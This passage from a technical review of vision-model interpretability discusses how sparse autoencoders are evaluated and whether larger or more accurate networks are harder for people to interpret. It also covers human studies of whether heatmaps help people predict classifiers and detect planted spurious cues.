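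Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from its explanation. Jacquier and colleagues trained Top-k SAEs with 8,192 features on whole-image vectors from three encoders. For CLIP on ImageNet, increasing the number of active features from 32 to 128 raised the explained variance from 77.5% to 87.3% but lowered the average MonoSemanticity score from 0.50 to 0.42. The trade-off was steeper for a ViT trained on class labels, whose score fell from 0.35 to 0.16.

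A dead feature is one that never becomes active. Under Top-k selection, a feature that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it may never recover. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With this loss, Jacquier and colleagues found at most 22 dead features for CLIP and 200 for SigLIP2 (2.4% of the dictionary), so dead features waste little capacity in these SAEs.

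Active features can still be vague. With $k = 32$ on CLIP, on average only 22% of the images that activated a feature belonged to the feature's most common class. Some of this spread is harmless, since a feature for fur should respond to many classes. Jacquier and colleagues raised the figure to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction, by adding a penalty during training. For each image, the penalty applies to the activations of features that TopK did not select for that image but selected for another in the same batch.

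### A benchmark with annotated concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested features against concepts that people had already annotated. The concepts were 312 bird attributes in the CUB dataset, such as a striped breast, and 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs.

The first step finds the features that match each attribute. An SAE may split one concept across several features, so the method builds a small group of them for each attribute. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images it covers, and picks another for the remainder. It stops at three features or when the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, no longer improves. Suppose four images show a striped breast. One feature is active on two of them, and a second is active on the other two and on one image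 without a striped breast. Their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.57 separately, but 0.89 together. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A match could still reflect correlation. In one SAE, the feature matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The second step therefore uses pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. An image-editing model changed a bird's attribute in 2,933 pairs (synCUB) and removed a type of object in 2,534 pairs (synCOCO), with classifiers and people checking the edits. The score for these pairs is

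$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2. The maximum is 1 for synCOCO, where objects are only removed.

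Trained SAEs clearly beat both untrained SAEs and random activations on the matching score and TAPAScore. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, was nearly the same for all three. Pach and colleagues designed this score for single features, but the result is a reason not to use its average as evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

Bigger dictionaries were often worse. For Top-k SAEs trained on CLIP vectors of the bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was mostly milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their advice may not apply to SAEs trained on millions of photographs. They tested only 128 to 4,096 features, trained on relatively small datasets, and suspect that the larger dictionaries overfitted the bird images.

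The features were also not very selective. On synCUB, features matched to unchanged attributes switched on or off in about 21% of cases, compared with 12% on synCOCO. This drift is substantial for edits meant to change one thing, though Klotz and colleagues call it low. Some of the drift may come from flaws in the images, since reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of synCUB pairs that the classifier had passed.

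Annotated benchmarks can't score features for concepts that nobody annotated. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, avoided annotations by having one model caption each cell of a 4-by-4 grid over the image. A language model read the captions and activations for five images, guessed the concept, and used that guess to predict activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Across 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the SAEs explained 89% to 99% of the variance.

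This score did not correlate strongly with the MonoSemanticity score or with measures of the dictionary's structure. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single such measure can verify that an SAE is interpretable. Two details weaken the result. In 18 of the 27 combinations, between 20% and 50% of features were active at once, which is far from sparse. Their MonoSemanticity scores were also always lowest for the sparsest SAE, the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found. Dividing by the number of pairs, as the published equation does, would produce that pattern. The language model's scores correlated moderately with human participants' scores (0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but that test covered two features and 14 images.

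### Stability across training runs

Fel and colleagues trained the same SAEs on the same data four times, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries of $m$ features, they paired the features as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of their directions:

$$\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle.$$

The average for a Top-k SAE on DINOv2 was 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts reappear when the SAE is trained with a new seed and the other half are replaced. The same average could also result from many features changing partially.

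Their remedy, the Archetypal SAE, restricts where directions can point. It first summarises the activations as 32,000 cluster centres $C$, then builds the dictionary as

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Each row of $W$ has non-negative entries that sum to 1, so every direction is a weighted average of real activations. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, adds a small learned correction $\Lambda$.

The table compares it with other methods on DINOv2. Convex NMF and semi-NMF are older ways to fit a dictionary. The last column gives the accuracy of the best single feature at indicating whether an object is present in artificial collages, each containing four objects from a set of 9 to 20.

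| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Accuracy on collages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 81% |
| SAE with activation penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 83% |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 76% |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 94% |

RA-SAE is as stable as the older methods and reconstructs as well as a Top-k SAE. Part of this stability may come from the starting point, since the published pseudocode starts each direction at a cluster centre. Runs that share the centres therefore begin with the same dictionary. A stable method can still be consistently wrong, so the collage results are important. Ordinary SAEs did no better than semi-NMF on the collages. Always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the number of possible objects, so 81% is not impressive. RA-SAE's 94% is much stronger evidence, though collages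 are simpler than photographs.

### Random baselines

An SAE can also score well despite having learned little. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real features, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the Top-k SAE recovered 43%. Most of the recovered directions were common. SAEs may also miss rare visual concepts. In the bird benchmark, none of the top four images for the features matched to "purple underparts" had purple underparts.

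On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. An SAE with a fixed decoder can still learn when to activate each direction, but the differences are so small that such scores can't confirm that an SAE has found the model's own directions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead and trained ordinary SAEs on it. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models.

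The trained vision SAEs in the annotated benchmark outperformed random controls, but those controls were easier to beat because they used an untrained SAE.

### A second model to validate

Most research groups have enough compute to train an SAE. Pach and colleagues used one A100 GPU and 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each. Korznikov and colleagues report that each of their language-model SAEs, with at least 73,728 features, took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens using one A100. Fel and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, with over 250 million patch vectors per epoch. Storing 250 million vectors of 768 numbers each takes about 384 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

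SAEs remove one obstacle to labelling units in large vision models, because they can isolate concepts that are not on any existing list. They can also be trained on any layer that produces vectors. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains them on randomly sampled patch activations from a ViT, and most labelling methods designed for units work on the resulting features. For this reason, Colin and colleagues used SAE features in their 2026 study of human understanding.

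But SAEs don't reduce the amount of labelling. One tenfold SAE for each of ViT-Base's twelve blocks would produce 92,160 features, compared with 36,864 hidden units. Researchers also have to check both that each label describes its feature and that the feature describes the network. Raw units need only the first check, because they are part of the network.

The second check is feasible for individual features. A researcher can change the feature and measure the output, or edit the image and see whether the feature responds. An SAE is therefore useful for suggesting concepts to test. There is much weaker evidence that its dictionary is a complete list of what the network represents. In the annotated benchmark, simple classifiers trained on the original CLIP vectors identified attributes considerably better than any SAE's matched features did. The network may therefore still be using watermarks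 even if an auditor finds no "watermark" feature in the dictionary.

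## Whether larger and more capable models are harder to interpret

In 2017, network dissection found more concept detectors in deeper networks, which suggested that these networks might be easier to understand. Later studies tested this directly by asking people to predict which images activate a unit or an SAE feature.

### Choosing between two images

Several later comparisons use a task from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate one channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activate it very little. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and chooses the one that activates the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time. If the strongly activating reference images all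 show floppy ears, for example, a photograph of a spaniel is a better choice than one of a bridge.

The reference images were either photographs or feature visualisations. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image made to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Software starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation $a_k$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big(a_k(x_t)-\lambda R(x_t)\big).$$

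Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the penalty $R$, with weight $\lambda$, discourages the noisy patterns that plain optimisation tends to produce. For a CNN channel, $a_k$ is usually the mean of the feature map. In theory, a synthetic image is more precise than a photograph. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it also show beaks, claws and sky, whereas a synthetic image should show only feathers.

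The photographs helped more than the visualisations. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with visualisations, and close to chance with no reference images. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with visualisations. People who knew about CNNs did no better than those who didn't, and choosing channels with especially clear visualisations made no significant difference.

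Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network responds to natural images. They add that they designed the task to get the best possible performance, with test images from the extremes of each channel's range.

### Visualisations that mislead

A feature visualisation can be completely wrong about a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that made a unit respond to feathers in photographs but produce a visualisation of a donut. The circuit combines a feather unit $F$, a donut unit $D$ and a classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In effect, the new unit computes

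$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Since optimisation starts from noise, which the classifier recognises as synthetic, it follows the donut unit throughout.

One technique replaced the visualisations of the whole last layer and lowered top-1 accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy. It added units that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the much stronger activations that visualisations cause.

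Both techniques require deliberately altering the network, which Geirhos and colleagues consider rarely plausible. However, they also report that unaltered networks process visualisations largely along different paths from natural images. This fits the finding that visualisations are less useful for predicting how a unit responds to photographs.

### Nine networks compared by people

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-image task to compare nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN with 89 million. The others were a ViT-B, a DenseNet, several versions of ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B. The CLIP models were trained on 400 million captioned images, compared with about one million ImageNet images for their counterparts.

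The researchers drew 84 random units from each network and showed each unit to 30 people. Of the more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed every quality check. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the references were photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the ViTs and ConvNeXt scored lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

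A network's ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, was also unrelated to its score with photographs. Scores with feature visualisations tended to fall as accuracy rose. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input scored higher with visualisations than the standard version, but photographs still helped far more.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units so that their study could detect a gap of about ten percentage points, which they regarded as the smallest that would matter in practice. The results are therefore evidence against a large benefit from scale, but the study could have missed a gain or loss of a few points.

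The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. In the main experiment, the two test photographs came from the extreme ends of a unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme test images for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. Moving only to the 99th percentile sharply reduced accuracy when the explanations were photographs, and left it close to chance when they were visualisations. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not always easy in the harder one. Participants had learned what a unit's strongest activations looked like, but much less about the rest of its behaviour. Labels based on top images have the same limitation.

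Human testing is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000, including platform fees. They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing DINOv3 would cost about $1.2 million.

### An automated score for 835 networks

To avoid this cost, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in 2024 with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Their software compares both test images with the reference images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a test image $q$ and a set of references $E$, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

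$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]-\big[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big]}{0.16}\right).$$

The plus and minus signs mark strongly and weakly activating images, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. (The published equation multiplies by 0.16. Because DreamSim's similarities cannot exceed 1, no unit could then score above about 0.65, although many do, so the software probably divides.)

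For example, suppose the spaniel photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating references and 0.2 to the weakly activating ones, while the bridge has 0.25 and 0.3. The differences are 0.3 and −0.05, so $p = \sigma(0.35/0.16)$, or about 0.90. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test images.

The score predicts human performance well. Its correlation with the human results was 0.98 across network averages and 0.80 across individual units, where noise in the human data limits the correlation to about 0.82. The score was also used to select, from the untested units in each of two networks, the 42 it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the easy units, worst on the hard ones, and in between on random units.

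The researchers then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the variation between networks came from their least interpretable units, since the most interpretable units scored about equally well in every network.

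The same pattern appeared while a single ResNet-50 was training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined over the remaining 99 passes as accuracy improved. Size cannot explain the decline, because the number of parameters stayed the same. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Even the untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A unit can therefore score highly because it responds to something simple, and a lower score does not necessarily mean that its responses are incoherent.

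Wider layers also tended to score higher than narrower ones, as superposition would predict. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation was 0.94, but it comes from the averages of only five groups, which hide most of the variation between layers. The study also measured a layer's width only relative to other layers. In addition, deeper layers scored higher and are often wider. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger networks. The main analysis relates scores to accuracy, input resolution, and the type, depth and width of layers, but not to a network's total parameter count.

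In an early test, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raised the average interpretability score of a ResNet-50 layer from 0.85 to as much as 0.92, but they brought no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91.

### Right answers without understanding the unit

Participants can sometimes solve the two-image task without knowing what a unit responds to, which affects comparisons between networks. For example, if the weakly activating references all show maize and one test image also shows maize, a participant can choose the other image.

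Colin and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%; 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%; 1,840 trials).

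In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting each network's baseline leaves ResNet-50 with 23 points and ViT-B/32 with about 27, which reverses their order.

But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 at most 46, and each achieved about 58% of its maximum. The control experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between networks, but not to conclude that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

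The automated score may have the same problem, because its formula uses similarity to the weakly activating references and its designers validated it against human answers from the same task. Colin and colleagues tested only two networks, so nobody knows how much baselines vary across the other 833 or whether correcting for them would weaken the relation with accuracy.

### Pointing at features and describing them

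Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. They tested six vision transformers: supervised ViT-S and ViT-B models, and roughly ViT-B-sized versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. To avoid polysemantic units, they tested SAE features from each network's final representation.

They used the same 559 ImageNet images to choose features for every network. For each image, they excluded features that were active on more than 10% of patches, then took the three that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them.

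In the pointing task, which measures localisability, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The score compares the heatmap value at the click with the other values in the same heatmap. If $p$ is the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's mean value, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

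Suppose the mean is higher than 70% of the pixels, which happens when a feature is active in a small area. A click on a pixel at the 91st percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85, and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance because it corresponds to the mean activation. But in this example, clicks at random positions would average only 0.4. In general, random clicks average $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, which is lower for features active in a small area.

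In the description task, participants wrote what they thought the feature represented. CLIP scored how well each description matched image crops around the feature's strongest activations, and another model scored how closely different participants' descriptions agreed. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives median scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

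| Network | Pointing | Pointing, second heatmap method | Description match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

Supervised ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on every measure. Randomly paired images and descriptions already score 0.19 on description match, so the differences on that measure are larger than they look. Scoring with six other image-text models also put supervised ViT-B first among the five ViT-B-sized networks and SigLIP last.

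The size of the gap in the pointing task is less certain because the main scores treat RISE heatmaps as the correct answer, and heatmap methods can disagree or be wrong. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with HSIC, another method that perturbs the image, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

The choice of images and features may also favour the supervised networks. The photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers selected features by their importance to an ImageNet classifier. Training a network to predict class labels may encourage features that match nameable categories, while DINOv2 learned without labels. Testing on images from other domains would show how much these choices contribute to the gap.

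Differences between the SAEs are another possible cause. ViT-S, ViT-B and CLIP had the three highest scores for pointing and description match, but their SAEs explained the least variance, 71% to 73%, compared with 80% to 90% for the other three networks. These SAEs may have captured mainly the clearest parts of the representation.

Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality doesn't explain the differences in pointing scores, because ViT-S and ViT-B had almost identical reconstruction quality but differed by 5.7 points in pointing. This shows that something else affects the scores, though reconstruction quality could still contribute. When they trained each SAE again with a new random seed and kept only the features that reappeared, pointing scores changed by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead.

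The study also shows how to make human testing cheaper. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 units, estimates of the network's average score varied by only 0.006 when the researchers used 60 of the units with all their trials. The estimates varied by 0.028 when they used all 80 units but only three trials on one image each. The main study therefore covered many features with few responses each. Participants received $2.95 each, or about $1,300 for the roughly 440 people recruited, before platform fees.

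### Features that are active in a small area

The strongest predictor of the scores was locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index of a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels:

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

$\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. For four pixels, the index is 1 if only one is active, about 0.59 if two are equally active, and 0 if all four are equally active.

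Across the six networks, average locality correlated with pointing (0.91), description match (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The paper calls these rank correlations, but they are probably ordinary correlations, because six untied ranks cannot produce 0.91 or 0.99. The scoring rule does not seem to cause the correlation with pointing, since random clicks score lower on local features. A plausible explanation is that a small active area shows people which part of the image to consider, whereas a feature active across a whole scene leaves them to guess what the regions have in common.

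DINOv3 was trained with an extra objective for patch tokens and scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 in the pointing task, which fits this explanation. But the two models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that objective.

Colin and colleagues also found that networks scored higher if they grouped broad categories of objects as people do. Using one dataset of human similarity judgements, the correlation was about 0.85 on all three measures. Using a second dataset, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement with people on fine visual distinctions did not predict the scores.

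These results come from more than 30 correlations, each based on the same six networks. With so many tests, one or two would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. After a strict correction for the number of tests, only the correlation between locality and description match remains significant.

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues had also looked for a relation of this kind among individual CNN units and found almost none. The rank correlation between a unit's interpretability and the local contrast of its feature maps was between −0.24 and 0.14, depending on the network. The sparseness of a unit's activations did not predict its interpretability either.

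The two findings are compatible because one concerns raw units within a network and the other concerns averages of SAE features across networks. A useful next step would be to test whether the more local features within each of the six transformers were easier to understand. That comparison would use thousands of features and avoid most of the differences between networks.

### Accuracy and interpretability

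Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely unrelated to task performance. None of their correlations was significant, but with only six networks, a correlation had to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to reach significance.

| Task | Pointing | Description match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
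| Grouping patches by object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

The correlations for classification and segmentation are all negative and fairly large. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pointing is −0.48, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relation or a moderate positive one. This estimate is close to the correlation of about −0.5 that the automated score gave for 835 networks. The two studies measured different things, but the newer result does not contradict the older one.

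The evidence favours a moderate negative relation between ImageNet accuracy and how easily people recognise what activates a unit. It does not show that accuracy requires obscure features, because accurate networks tend to be newer and often differ from older ones in architecture, training data and objective. The result from a single ResNet-50 avoids these differences, but it shows only that later training lowered that network's automated score.

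### What is known about size

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. For example, the CLIP networks in the 2023 study had far more training data than their ImageNet counterparts, but they also learned from captions instead of class labels. A gain in interpretability from more data could have offset a drop from training on captions, or the reverse. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP differ from supervised ViT-B in both data and training objective but hardly at all in size, so their lower scores do not show that larger networks are harder to interpret.

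The 2026 study's clearest comparison of size is between its two supervised transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters. It scored higher than ViT-S on pointing and agreement, and almost the same on description match. If anything, this suggests that the larger network was easier to interpret, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

The human studies also stop at just under 90 million parameters. Colin and colleagues tested the ViT-B-sized version of DINOv3, not the one with 6.7 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models persists at larger sizes. Zimmermann and colleagues argued in 2023 that testing larger networks was unlikely to change the results much. Extending that claim to ViT-22B is a long extrapolation, because it has about 250 times as many parameters as the largest network they tested.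 Larger models can also show new behaviour, such as the outlier tokens that appear only in the larger DINOv2 models.

The evidence so far shows that increasing network size from about 7 million to 89 million parameters did not make individual units much easier for people to understand. It does not show that larger networks have units that are harder to understand, and it provides very little information about networks with billions of parameters. A direct test would be to train one architecture at several sizes with the same data and objective, then give people the same pointing and description tasks for each size. Researchers would also have to decide how to scale SAE dictionaries with the network, because a dictionary too small for the largest model could make its features look vaguer than they are.

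## Whether explanations help people predict models and find faults

Someone who recognises what activates a unit may still be unable to predict the network's output for a new photograph, or to notice that the network relies on the wrong evidence. Researchers have given people explanations and measured how well they predict outputs, spot errors and find faults.

### Learning to predict a network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps teach people how a classifier behaves. Each participant studied five images, each shown with the classifier's prediction and a heatmap, and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. Participants did this three times. The new images had no heatmaps, because a heatmap can reveal a prediction without teaching anything about the classifier.

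About 240 people completed each of three tasks, with roughly 30 per condition. The husky task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The leaf task used two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The fox task used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses. In the husky and fox tasks, the network was wrong on half the images, so people couldn't predict its output just by recognising the animal. A control group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking regions without using the network.

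The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control, ignores the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Colin and colleagues define a method's utility as how accurately people predict a model when shown the method's heatmaps, divided by how accurately they do so without heatmaps. Grad-CAM's utility in the husky task was 82/62, or about 1.3. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions in that task. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so in the leaf task, and no method helped in the fox task.

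Their explanation is that knowing where the evidence lies is enough when the regions look different, as snow and fur do, but not when two foxes differ only in the shape or colour of their ears. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes. The correlation was strong but rests on only three tasks. Another possible explanation is that the fox classifier follows no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

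### Judging whether a prediction is right

A user who doesn't know the right answer may hope the explanation will expose a mistake. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined this in *HIVE*, with 19 studies of 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four heatmaps for the same image, one per candidate class, and chose which class they thought was correct and which they thought the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

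The results for Grad-CAM were:

| Participants' response | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class (chance 25%) | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Chose the network's class (chance 25%) | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When judging predictions about birds, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. If half the predictions had been right, participants would have judged 52.6% of them correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes any prediction seem convincing. But no group judged predictions without explanations, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to answer "correct".

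When the network misclassified a bird, participants identified the class it had predicted about twice as often as the true class. The heatmaps therefore contained some information about the network, but that information didn't help people correct the error. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap only shows what the network did, so people need to know about birds to see that the network used bad evidence.

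HIVE also tested networks that compare image parts with stored examples. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE's questions suit those networks poorly, partly because participants don't see the activation values the networks use.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a ResNet-34's label for each image. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class, while one group saw no explanation. The study compared these groups with an automatic rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence level.

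With the results weighted to match the natural mix of ImageNet images, the automatic rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people shown confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time. People who also saw heatmaps scored six to eight percentage points above the rule. However, one of the heatmap methods marked only the most prominent object and never used the classifier. People shown its heatmaps did about as well as those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the benefit may come from directing attention to the object.

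On a test set with many difficult images, including some altered to fool the network, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were barely more accurate than people shown only confidence scores (72.6% against 72.4%). Showing people similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1%. On dog breeds, which most participants didn't know well, people shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule. On altered dog images, both kinds of explanation tended to make people accept the network's mistakes.

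### Automatic scores and human benefit

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps with better localisation scores led to better decisions, using 150 correctly classified images from each dataset. The correlation between localisation and human accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, depending on the measure. It ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on the dog dataset and for a second method on both datasets. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction.

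These correlations probably understate the true relation, because some combinations of image and heatmap had only two users, which makes accuracy for a single image very noisy. Still, the results don't support choosing a heatmap method for human use by its localisation score.

Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relation between how much explanations helped people predict a model and how well they scored on the deletion test, a measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness may be necessary for a useful explanation, but people also have to understand the heatmap and apply what it shows to new images.

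### Planted faults

A false cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues and asked whether explanations reveal them to someone who doesn't already suspect them.

They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured

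$$P\big(f(x+\text{cue})=j \mid f(x)\neq j\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $j$ is the class with the planted cue. A network counted as faulty if this probability exceeded 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The strongest available test of fault-finding uses a network whose fault is already known. The researchers know what the network relies on and where it is in the image, and they have measured its effect without using an explanation. The test also includes a network without the fault, which they need to count false alarms.

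False alarms were common. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For plain gradients on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the clean one. On dogs, it was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the clean one, so the clean network's heatmaps were closer to the ideal map even though that network ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the weight-randomisation test, had the highest similarity on faulty networks but also produced more false alarms. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

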